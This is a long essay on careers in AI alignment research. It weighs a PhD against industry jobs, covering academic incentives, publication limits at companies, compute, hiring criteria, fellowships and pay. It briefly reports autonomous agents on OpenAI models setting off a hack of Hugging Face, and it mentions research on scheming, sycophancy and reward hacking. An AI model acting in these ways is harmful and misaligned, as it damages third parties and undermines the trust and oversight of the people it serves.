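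Students need papers, but how many depends on the job they want next. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, academics often respond to a project idea by asking whether it would make a publishable and popular paper. They compete for grants from committees that look for prestigious publications and have their own views about which topics to fund, so many people work in fashionable areas. A student who hopes to become a professor has to take these pressures into account, but one who plans to join a safety organisation has more freedom in choosing projects, because those employers mainly want to see good work.

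The pressure to publish can distort a student's choice of project. Suppose a student can spend a year on one ambitious project with a 30% chance of producing a paper, or on two safe projects with a 60% chance each. If the ambitious paper would help alignment ten times as much as a safe one, the ambitious project's expected value to the field is two and a half times that of the two safe projects together. But it leaves the student with a 70% chance of having no paper that year, compared with 16% for the safe projects. Unreliable peer review makes the safe choice more tempting, since even excellent work may be rejected.

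Nobody in this debate has measured what reviewers reward, but two attempts at closely related problems show what suits a conference. Collin Burns, whose work as a PhD student Lawsen praised, looked for a way to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, without using labelled answers. Burns and three co-authors tested the method on standard question-answering datasets and published the results, including its accuracy, at ICLR in 2023. In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center wrote a long online report about how to elicit a model's knowledge. They proposed methods and described imaginary cases in which each would fail. Many alignment researchers thought the problem was central, but the report had no experiments and left the problem open, so it would have fitted a machine-learning conference badly.

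So academia has room for alignment research, but it favours the parts that come with a score. Some people see this as a sensible division of labour. One commenter on the forum post suggested that the alignment community should create the ImageNet of alignment and leave academics to build its AlexNet. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images, and AlexNet is the program whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest helped start the current boom in AI.)

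Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, doubted that academics are better even at well-defined problems. His example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step how a model computes its answers. He thought Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The post's author replied that academics had made most of the important advances in interpretability as a whole, including LIME and SHAP. These methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer. They are useful for checking a loan decision but would not reveal that a model is deceiving someone. The reply therefore only partly answers Byrnes.

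Another commenter questioned whether anyone can break alignment into smaller problems yet. In a field without agreed methods, simplifying a problem without losing what matters may be the hardest part. If so, a student could perfectly solve a neat subproblem from a list and achieve little. The post's author answered that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that the field would make more progress by optimising imperfect measures than by having almost none.

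The word "safety" can also cover research that has little to do with alignment. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the terms that appear together in peer-reviewed safety papers. The largest group of terms concerns trust, accountability and safety assurance. Another concerns controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments, and researchers mostly test these methods in simulation. This work extends ordinary safety engineering, and some of it may help with advanced AI. But a student could publish several such papers without studying a model that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

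The complaint that academics study only current systems is somewhat weaker than it was. The commenter who made it expected AGI to be quite different from existing machine-learning systems, so aligning those systems would teach researchers little. The post's author objected that this complaint would also apply to the work of Olah and Anthropic, and that deep learning looked like the only viable path to AGI. Current systems also now fail in ways that were hypothetical not long ago. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described an incident in which autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Studying how current agents go wrong probably brings a student much closer to the core difficulties than it would have a few years ago.

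The incentive to work on quick, measurable subproblems is a more lasting worry. AI agents beat people at improving known scores in Chen and colleagues' contest, so students who follow this incentive may be training for the part of research that AI takes over first.

### How freely students can choose their topics

Gleave and colleagues argue that a supervisor's incentives mostly match the student's. Other academics judge supervisors partly by how well their students do, so supervisors want students to publish well-known work and get top research jobs. A student is also more or less guaranteed funding for three to five years and, with a hands-off supervisor, can work on almost any topic, which few employers would promise a newcomer. Gleave and colleagues think the funding lasts long enough to try two or more ambitious, risky research agendas.

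Of these advantages, only the freedom does much for alignment. A supervisor who benefits from a student's success has a reason to help the student succeed by academic standards, but no particular reason to care whether the research reduces the risk from AI. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that academic incentives are mostly unrelated to real-world impact, and that many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental work. One reader even doubted that supervisors have much incentive to train students, and had heard that many don't bother.

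Students' freedom depends a great deal on who pays. They have little if they work on a professor's grant project, or if their supervisor controls every detail or rejects most of their ideas. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* advises applicants to ask whether they could pursue whatever they wanted and whether the supervisor already has a clear plan for them. They should also ask where their salary would come from and what the professor promised in return for the money.

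One commenter's only advice to prospective students was that they don't have to do what the professor says. Refusing is much easier for a student with their own scholarship than for one paid from the professor's grant.

Giving universities money for alignment may not produce more alignment research. Byrnes suspected that a university given money for a professorship in AGI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were going to do anyway, and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. He preferred to fund a specific project led by a specific professor. A funder who follows this advice is more likely to get alignment research, but a student hired for the project has less freedom. An applicant who already agrees with the project may lose nothing, but one who wants to develop a different agenda should look for other funding.

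### What companies reward

Companies can also redirect their researchers. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved to other work within the past year. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and isn't alignment research, but it won two of its creators a Nobel Prize. If Google can reassign scientists this celebrated, a newly hired safety researcher can't count on keeping a topic.

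Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial work, but that this would probably be harder now. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that William Saunders, who was on OpenAI's former Superalignment team, says he quit because the company put "newer, shinier products" ahead of safety. Both men left OpenAI, and employees who stayed may see things differently.

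*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. It covers 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an AI model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by topic. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2026.

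Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered a set of risks that appear once people use the systems, such as misinformation, medical errors and manipulation. Company papers also had more influence, at least on other researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

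Strauss and colleagues regard this concentration on alignment and testing as a failing, because it leaves harms to today's users understudied. For someone who wants to do alignment research, the same figures suggest that companies are a better place to find colleagues with similar interests. They are also evidence against the claim that commercial pressure drives alignment out of companies. Strauss and colleagues attribute the concentration to both commercial motives and concern about existential risk, which had influenced researchers before the companies had much to sell.

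Some neglected topics matter for alignment, though. One group covers sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which it scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers found about 6 company papers and 16 university papers on sycophancy, reward hacking or persuasion, and none that dealt with addiction to AI systems. The true numbers are probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for particular words. They also counted only published work, so they could not distinguish a topic that companies ignore from one they study privately.

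Even if commercial pressure doesn't drive alignment research out, it may determine which kinds survive. *Who aligns the alignment researchers* argues that incentives draw both researchers and organisations towards making AI more capable, and that this is clearer for organisations. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. A model that does what users ask is easier to sell, so the same research may make current models safer while speeding up the development of more dangerous ones.

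Academics can advance capabilities too, and when they publish a method, every developer can use it. But if a project would advance capabilities, a student can drop it more easily than an employee whose manager wants it finished. A newcomer also has less reason to do safety work that improves products, since companies will pay for it anyway. Work that would reduce risk without helping sales is more likely to depend on researchers funded by scholarships or sympathetic donors.

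### Limits on publishing

Company researchers can't always tell outsiders what they find. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made publishing harder. According to the parts of the report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had begun to hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. A six-month wait does alignment fairly little harm if the paper then comes out, but it is a long time for a student who needs the paper to apply for a job.

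Suppressing unwelcome results is worse. Drawing on the same investigation, Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If this is true, outsiders who read only the published papers will overrate both companies' systems.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process involved an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The employee said this affected which projects people started, since nobody wants to spend months on something they won't be allowed to publish. If that is common, counting rejected papers would understate the effect of review, because some research is never started.

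The best-known public dispute at OpenAI was about economics. Tom Cunningham left its economic research team in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on "hard subjects", because it was responsible for putting AI into the world. OpenAI says it has only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Forecasts of job losses threaten a company's reputation differently from a paper on deceptive models, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI treats alignment results. It does show that a researcher and an employer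 can disagree about the purpose of research, and that the employer usually wins.

People at outside organisations face limits too if they need a company's cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said external evaluators should be free to publish their main findings. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions accurately. It said evaluators it already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the full text of reports.

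The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how this can affect a non-profit's work. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and only received a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and METR and Redwood edited its emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that some of their decisions about what to write and remove reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Academics who study downloaded models don't have this worry, but nobody could have investigated this incident that way.

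### Funders of non-profits

Non-profits don't face pressure to sell a product, but they depend on donors, a few of whom supply much of the money. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, including universities and individual researchers. American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so a professor who wants to support an alignment student may apply to the same donors as a non-profit.

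A few donors and researchers who know one another well can all favour the same idea. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models have complained that newcomers to the field reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in mainstream conferences.

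This fashion affects universities too. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who work on interpretability, wrote in 2024 that demand from students and funders had pushed some of their colleagues into mechanistic interpretability. A student who chooses the field because money and supervisors are available is responding to incentives much as an employee does.

Academic reviewers can still help because many of them don't share the alignment community's assumptions. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compared studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with flawed research on ape language from 50 years ago. They worried that a tight-knit group of authors who already expected dangerous AI might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Even a reviewer who finds the larger concern far-fetched can help such authors by demanding a control experiment.

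Publishing at conferences is slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest ones take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. But students and employees can both post a paper online before submitting it, so the delay is a weak reason to avoid a university.

### Compute, models and getting results used

Less than a decade ago, researchers could train a language model with a handful of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. By 2025, Transformer reports, training a leading model took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. No PhD student will train a model on that scale, but many alignment projects need far less computing.

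Graphics card memory limits which models a university lab can work with. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually take two bytes each to store, so a model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on one good card. Retraining the whole model by a standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, which requires at least two of the 80-gigabyte cards common in research clusters. A model with a trillion parameters would need 25 of those cards just to store it.

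In a reply to a reader of *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, its author called access to compute a "medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a model of about seven billion parameters, and they can afford to run leading models or make small adjustments to them. A 48-hour run of five agents like those in Chen and colleagues' contest would cost less than $1,000. But the author often dropped ideas during the PhD for lack of compute. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the experiments that nobody ran.

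Paying customers also depend on the company's rules. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model less useful for advanced AI development. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports complaints that outside researchers would find it harder to judge what the model could do. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits and said it would tell users when they applied, but kept them in place. A student who is told about the limits won't mistake deliberate interference for a weakness of the model, but still can't run the experiments they block.

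Open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, avoid this problem but tend to be less capable than the leading closed ones. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a model six months behind the leading one can complete tasks about 35–40% as long, and a model a year behind can complete tasks only an eighth to a sixth as long. The older model may work well for studying how models represent facts, but badly for studying how an agent hides a mistake during a long project.

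Companies also have information that academics can't buy. Strauss and colleagues list usage records, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour and internal test results. When companies share such material with academics, they usually restrict access tightly and require approval before publication. A student who accepts these terms gives up some of the independence that makes academic research valuable.

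Employees can also get a result used more easily, because they can ask the people who train the model to try it, whereas an academic has to interest someone with a larger budget. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says that most academic papers have no effect on the real world, but makes an exception for basic research, which is supposed to supply parts for later breakthroughs. Isola, by contrast, tells students that they arguably have more influence when they work in public than in secret.

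Whether a published method reduces more risk than one a company keeps secret depends partly on how many developers need it. Suppose five companies pose equal risk. A secret method that one company is certain to adopt covers a fifth of the risk. A published method covers the same share on average if each company has a 20% chance of adopting it. The chance is probably lower than 20% for a small improvement to one company's training process, and may be higher for a test that regulators could require of everyone. Companies also publish some of their work, and students can bring unpublished ideas to the companies that hire them.

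### What each kind of research needs

Interpretability is one of the better subjects for a PhD because researchers need access to a model's internals but rarely need to train a large model. A student could build the lie detector from the earlier example on an open-weight model with one or two graphics cards, and publish the result even if it embarrassed the model's developer. The student could not test the detector on the newest closed model, but an employee with access could, and might also learn that the newer model represents falsehoods differently.

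Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, vary more in what they require. An academic can write a new test and run it on any publicly available model. Strauss and colleagues point out that such tests cover only failures that researchers already know how to measure, and that the next model has probably seen the test questions in training. Dangerous capabilities are best tested before release, possibly with the safeguards turned off, which requires the developer's consent. The developer's employees can get this access to the model most easily, but they are judging their employer's product.

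Independence matters more in evaluation than in most research, because people use the results to decide whether a company's system is safe. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators asking for control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Until companies agree to this, a student can test public models freely, or perhaps private ones on the company's terms. An independent non-profit with several evaluators and a history of working with developers has more bargaining power than a single student.

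Research on new training methods is best suited to companies. Students can try a method on a small model, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, but they usually can't check whether it still works on a model a hundred times larger. That matters for alignment because a method that stops a small model from deceiving people might teach a more capable one to deceive them better. Employees can test for this, though they have to compete for the company's computers. Research on training methods also raises the strongest worries about advancing capabilities, and Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 were most likely to hinder students doing this kind of work.

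Theoretical research needs time and good colleagues but hardly any compute, so universities are at little disadvantage to companies. In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Byrnes thought that independent researchers such as Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, and the non-profit MIRI, were making more progress than anyone in academia. The post's author agreed, but said that academics still had to be convinced to take part, and guessed that mathematicians would be a hundred times better at these problems if the problems became popular enough. For a student, it matters a great deal whether a supervisor will accept two years of work on a definition that might turn out to be useless. Without such a supervisor, the student will be under pressure to prove a theorem about an easier problem.

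## Getting into a safety organisation without a doctorate

Few employers now insist on a PhD for alignment work, but most want evidence of ability that many new graduates don't have.

### What employers ask for

DeepMind's old rule was that research scientists needed a PhD, but in 2022 its alignment teams said they would hire one without the degree who could show comparable research skill, though they did not expect to see such candidates in practice. In early 2025 they repeated the offer without that caveat. One commenter on Gleave and colleagues' defence of PhDs thought that no other leading AI company required the degree and that DeepMind was relaxing its requirement too.

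By the summer of 2026, DeepMind's safety team had mostly stopped treating engineering and science as separate jobs. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe a single role, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean towards engineering and others towards science. They do not mention a PhD. They look for people who take initiative and who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. Some of the roles depend more on engineering than on research experience, but the researchers must also be fairly skilled engineers. Applicants can use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most applicants who don't to fail.

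Google still lists scientist and engineer jobs under separate titles, but some scientist posts now have the same minimum degree as engineering posts. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research. DeepMind (2026) set the same minimum degree for a research scientist working on loss of control, with two years of engineering experience, but also required experience in a frontier AI research and development environment. Only a few companies build frontier systems, so that experience may be harder to get than a PhD.

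Anthropic's requirements are similar. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so candidates need no formal credentials. They need significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and some experience of contributing to AI research. Anthropic prefers people who like fast collaborative projects to those who like long solo ones, which counts against the habits that some PhDs teach. Expectations differ between its teams. For a post on training models to be honest and harmless, Anthropic listed a master's degree, a PhD or equivalent experience.

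About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, according to the company's *Shape how AI meets the world*, and some never went to college. The share was the same in the informal count from when the company had 24 technical staff. Applicants with PhDs could still be more likely to be hired. If a fifth of applicants have PhDs and half of hires do, an applicant with a PhD is four times as likely to be hired as one without, though ability and experience could explain some or all of the difference. Anthropic advises applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of the CV.

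OpenAI's safety teams also differ in how they treat a PhD. The *Researcher, Alignment* posting lists a PhD or equivalent research experience among the things that would help someone do well. The job involves turning a vague question about a model's behaviour into an experiment and deciding what the results support, which is close to what a research lead does. The posting for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* mentions no degree, and OpenAI welcomes applicants who have never worked on safety. For that role, it looks for people who can take an ambiguous project from start to finish.

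Outside the companies, the UK's AI Security Institute wanted applicants to its Model Transparency team in spring 2026 to have a track record of relevant, high-quality work, which could include blog posts as well as technical publications. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work, would consider people with no research background. It looked for ideas about open problems, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and signs that the applicant had thought a lot about alignment. The centre is a small and unusual employer, so its criteria are weak evidence of what other non-profits want.

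Many of these advertisements include the phrase "or equivalent experience", but someone with a PhD has usually spent about five years doing research, and a person without one has to get comparable experience somewhere else. The gap is smaller for engineering posts. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepMind's rough test is that someone who can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours is probably worth interviewing. Three hundred hours is less than two months of full-time work. A hiring manager at Anthropic suggested the similar test of writing a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library, or fixing a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks. Coding agents can now do much of this work, so passing either test probably proves less than it used to.

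### Where a PhD still counts

Professors need a PhD, and it is still the standard qualification for some other jobs, though employers accept alternatives. For a senior post on the safety of its Gemini models, DeepMind (2026) asked for six years of work in the field, at least one publication, and a PhD or equivalent practical experience. For a post studying society after AGI, DeepMind (2026) asked for a PhD in a subject such as economics, law or political science, or equivalent experience. A PhD may therefore be more useful for policy research than for running experiments on models.

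Some public institutions have similar expectations. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asked for professional experience as well as a PhD or equivalent experience for a senior post in defence and national security. The post wasn't in alignment, but researchers who hope to advise governments may face the same requirement.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* grants that a PhD could also help someone rise higher in some organisations after they are hired. 80,000 Hours describes a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science as fairly common in theoretical research, even outside universities, though not always necessary. Employers rarely explain rejections, so an applicant without the degree who fails to get a senior post will probably never find out whether a PhD would have changed the result.

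### How fellowships work, and how well

People without research experience can try to get it through a fellowship, which typically pays a stipend. MATS is the best known. Other options include the Astra Fellowship and the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which Anthropic's researchers mentor people from outside the company. Anthropic does not currently offer internships, so its fellowship is the closest thing to a trial period there.

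Fellows get less mentoring than a good PhD student, mainly because the programmes are short. One commenter on Gleave and colleagues' post pointed out that many researchers are keen to give half an hour a week to training newcomers, which matches the hour every other week that Gleave and colleagues consider the minimum for most people. At that rate, a fellow gets six hours over a twelve-week programme, while a PhD student mentored 48 weeks a year gets 120 hours over five years. Six hours with the right person can still stop a newcomer from wasting a year on a hopeless idea.

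Fellowships are also small compared with universities. Another commenter admired MATS but called it tiny, and argued that only academia could produce high-quality researchers at scale in the next few years. Two cohorts a year of about 120 people each would make about 240 fellows, while 1,772 people earned computer science doctorates in the United States in the year to June 2024. Most of those graduates don't work on alignment, though, so fellowships may well produce a larger share of new alignment researchers than these totals suggest. A third commenter offered to bet that AI companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would.

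Mentoring also happens outside the large programmes. Farquhar and Shah encourage members of their team to advise outside researchers, partly because some good projects don't need a company's models or computers. In the year to early 2025, about ten members of the team did a substantial amount of this, supervising roughly 50 people, who produced about 25 papers. Farquhar and Shah report that many of the people their team has advised now work full-time on safety, including at Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, but they give no number.

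MATS has published more about its alumni, but it collects the figures itself, and its 2024 survey covered only the former fellows who responded.

Among earlier MATS alumni, 75% work in the field, but that figure covers only people who got in. MATS has one place for every 18 applicants, so only about 4% of applicants enter the field through the programme. The others may still find a way in, perhaps through another fellowship or a PhD, but nobody has published figures on how many do.

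A fellowship doesn't rule out a PhD. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* recommended attending fellowships during the degree, because a PhD is the easiest source of research funding for someone who has none. The post's author thinks the fellowship should come first, when it can still affect the decision to enrol. That seems right for people who are unsure whether they like research, since a few months is a much smaller commitment than a PhD.

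### Two early successes

People often cite Daniel Ziegler as proof that nobody needs a PhD. He left a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got a job there as a research engineer. 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2018 and contrasted his six weeks of preparation with the six years the PhD might have taken.

The comparison is a little misleading. Ziegler was hardly a typical applicant, since Stanford had already admitted him to one of the most competitive programmes in the world. He had also learned most of what he needed before those six weeks began. And he was applying for an engineering job, which even defenders of the PhD think doesn't require one.

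Chris Olah has no degree. He became known for unusually clear online explanations of neural networks, worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, and co-founded Anthropic, where he leads research on interpretability. He started when very few people were trying to understand the insides of neural networks, and he helped create the field. Someone who starts today has to stand out among far more people. A background like his is unusual even at companies that don't care about degrees. An OpenAI employee who also has no undergraduate degree commented on Gleave and colleagues' post that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs, but rarely people without a first degree.

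These stories show that direct entry can work, but not how often it does. Suppose 1,000 people try to become research leads without a PhD and 20 succeed, while 50 people try with one and 5 succeed. The first route would produce four times as many success stories, even though its success rate was 2%, compared with 10% for the second. We rarely hear from people who prepared for six weeks and failed the interview. Stories about successful PhD students similarly leave out the students who quit.

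Ziegler's story is better evidence that applicants lose little by trying. DeepMind's safety team usually takes at least a couple of months from application to offer, and Anthropic lets rejected candidates apply again after a year. Someone considering a five-year PhD can reasonably spend six weeks finding out whether they need it.

### Whether a new employee adds a researcher to the field

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also contains an argument in favour of the degree, which is that a student who enrols may add a person to the safety field. The PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety. A safety organisation that turns down one applicant will hire another who also cares about safety, so a new employee mostly takes a job that another safety researcher would have done.

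How much the employee adds depends partly on how much better they are than the runner-up. If 100 people apply and their productivity follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is a fifth of the average, the best applicant will be about 5% more productive than the second best. But research productivity may be heavy-tailed, with a few people producing much more than the rest. Under one standard heavy-tailed distribution (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2), the best applicant has an even chance of being at least 40% more productive than the next, however many people apply. Interviews are unreliable, so employers sometimes miss the best applicant, and the typical gap between the person hired and the runner-up is smaller than these figures.

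To compare this with a PhD, suppose, for illustration, that a year of the new employee's work is worth 100. In the heavy-tailed case, a year of the runner-up's work would be worth about 71, so taking the job adds about 29 a year. If productivity follows the bell curve, the job adds only 5. Now suppose the same person would do work worth 50 a year as a PhD student, and there is an 80% chance that the place would otherwise have gone to somebody who did nothing for safety. Enrolling then adds 40 a year, which is more than the job adds in either case.

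But these sums leave out what the runner-up does next. If that person finds other safety work worth 35 a year, taking the job adds 64 in the heavy-tailed case, which is clearly better than enrolling. In the bell-curve case it adds 40, the same as enrolling. The runner-up might also take another contested job and displace someone else, and this can continue until somebody leaves the field or finds work that nobody else would have done. The case against taking the job is strongest if the last person displaced gives up on safety altogether.

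The argument that a runner-up would have done much of the same work is weakest where the employer would rather leave a post empty than hire that person, because all of the new employee's work is then additional. DeepMind's safety team may be such a case. Very few of its applicants reach the final interviews, and Farquhar and Shah believe the team could speed up its work with more people. They also find it plausible that much of the team's work would not have been done by anyone else. They were recruiting when they wrote this, so they had reason to stress how much a new colleague would matter.

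80,000 Hours instead argues that safety jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers. An organisation with enough money but too few managers can't also hire the runner-up. A junior employee there mostly takes a place that would have gone to another junior, however talented both are, while someone who can supervise others makes room for several more people. The replacement argument therefore applies much more to individual contributors than to leads.

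A professor known for alignment research will attract many applicants who want to do it, so the one who misses out would probably have worked on alignment too. If the chance that the place would have gone to someone uninterested in safety falls from 80% to 20%, enrolling adds only 10 a year instead of 40. A professor with no interest in alignment has fewer such applicants but may not let the student work on it, and then the student's own work is worth less than 50. The argument works best for a student whose supervisor works on something else but gives students real freedom, or for one who brings a scholarship and can choose the topic. Such places exist, but an applicant can't assume that any PhD offer is one of them.

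PhD students who leave academia after graduating compete for the same jobs as everyone else, and may then displace another safety researcher. Enrolling therefore reliably adds someone to the field only for the length of the PhD. The effect lasts longer if the graduate becomes a professor in a post that would have gone to someone outside safety, or a lead who allows an organisation to grow. The second case depends on whether a PhD is better than a job at turning people into leads, which the replacement argument can't settle.

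### From contributor to lead

Gleave and colleagues doubt that promoting contributors often works for organisations short of research leads, because contributors rarely get to test their own ideas. They do think a contributor job can be a good way to spend the first year or two. Someone who then starts a PhD may be able to skip the period of assisting older students. To keep the option of a PhD open, they advise choosing a job where one can publish and earn a strong recommendation letter.

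80,000 Hours is more optimistic. It describes moving up from a contributor job as an established way to become a lead. Like Rogers-Smith, it says the line between the two roles is blurring at some large companies.

The comments under Gleave and colleagues' post are mixed on how well companies train researchers hired without PhDs. The OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree thought such hires get at least some research mentorship, but said they typically arrive with experience. This employee had already published papers without much mentoring before joining, so the case is weaker evidence that a company can train a researcher from scratch. Another commenter, who knew Google and DeepMind only through friends, thought the incentives and structure there were poorly suited to training researchers from scratch. A third had a vague sense that research engineers learned less about research at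 DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

DeepMind's safety team has since become a more promising place to move between engineer and scientist roles. Engineers could already lead projects there in 2022, and by early 2025 most members of the team could choose their own projects if Shah and enough colleagues agreed. Choosing projects gives them practice similar to what a PhD is supposed to give in choosing research questions. The team now hires scientists and engineers into much the same role, so an engineer who proposes a good project faces less of a formal barrier. Newcomers may still find it harder than published researchers do to persuade colleagues to join a project.

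Anthropic goes further, telling applicants that engineers will have as much influence on the company's direction as anyone else and that all its papers have engineers among the authors, often as first author. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work but hasn't necessarily chosen the question. Ziegler, for instance, was first author of a 2019 OpenAI paper on training language models from human preferences, which extended a method that Paul Christiano and others had published two years earlier. Anthropic also says it works as one team on a few large research efforts, so an engineer there could write several important papers without ever having to decide what the next effort should be.

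If contributors can hand most of their programming to coding agents, they may spend more of their time deciding which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. This practice could prepare them to lead sooner than Gleave and colleagues expected in 2024. But companies using agents could need fewer contributors, which would make the first job harder to get.

DeepMind's and Anthropic's recruiting pages don't list the share of engineers who lead projects five years after joining. Applicants can get a rough idea by asking a team who proposed its last few projects and how many of those people joined as contributors without a PhD.

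## Pay, mental health and immigration status

Someone offered both a PhD place and a safety job also has to consider money, health and, for many foreigners, the right to stay in the country.

### Stipends and salaries

American PhD students in computer science usually pay no tuition and receive a stipend or a part-time research salary. Stanford's minimum for a research assistant who officially works 20 hours a week is about $14,615 a quarter (*2026-27 Minimum Assistantship Salary Table*, 2026), or $58,460 a year (*For Directors of Graduate Admissions*). MIT pays doctoral students on fellowships $52,764, or up to $60,678. From October 2026, Berkeley pays $3,174 to $4,480 a month for half-time work, or about $38,000 to $54,000 over twelve months (University of California, *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale*). The minimum at Georgia Tech is only $2,291 a month.

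British stipends are lower but tax-free. UKRI, the national research funder, sets a minimum of £21,805 for the students it funds in 2026–27, according to its *Guidance for training grant holders*. The minimum for those in London is £23,805, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students*.

American universities sometimes advertise a total much larger than the wages. The University of California's *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026) values the package of one half-time researcher, who has dependants and comes from outside California, at $102,943, of which $52,212 is wages. Most of the rest is tuition and fees, which someone with a job wouldn't owe, but about $19,000 is health insurance and childcare payments, which would help a family.

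Safety jobs can pay several times as much. In January 2026, Anthropic offered alignment researchers in San Francisco a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000, plus equity. In March, a copy of the advertisement on an investor's jobs board gave the range as $350,000 to $500,000. A job board listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) at £250,000 to £270,000. Government jobs pay less. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement for the Model Transparency team, the AI Security Institute says it expects most hires to earn £85,000 to £95,000. About half of that is base salary, on which the Institute also pays a pension contribution of almost 29%.

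The table shows how much income a student would give up in four cases, using the bottom of each advertised range. The $150,000 salary is hypothetical and represents a lower-paying employer.

| Alternative to the PhD | Doctoral pay | Length | Income forgone before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $315,000 at Anthropic | $58,460 at Stanford | 5 years | $1,283,000 |
| $150,000 for two years, then $315,000 | $58,460 at Stanford | 5 years | $953,000 |
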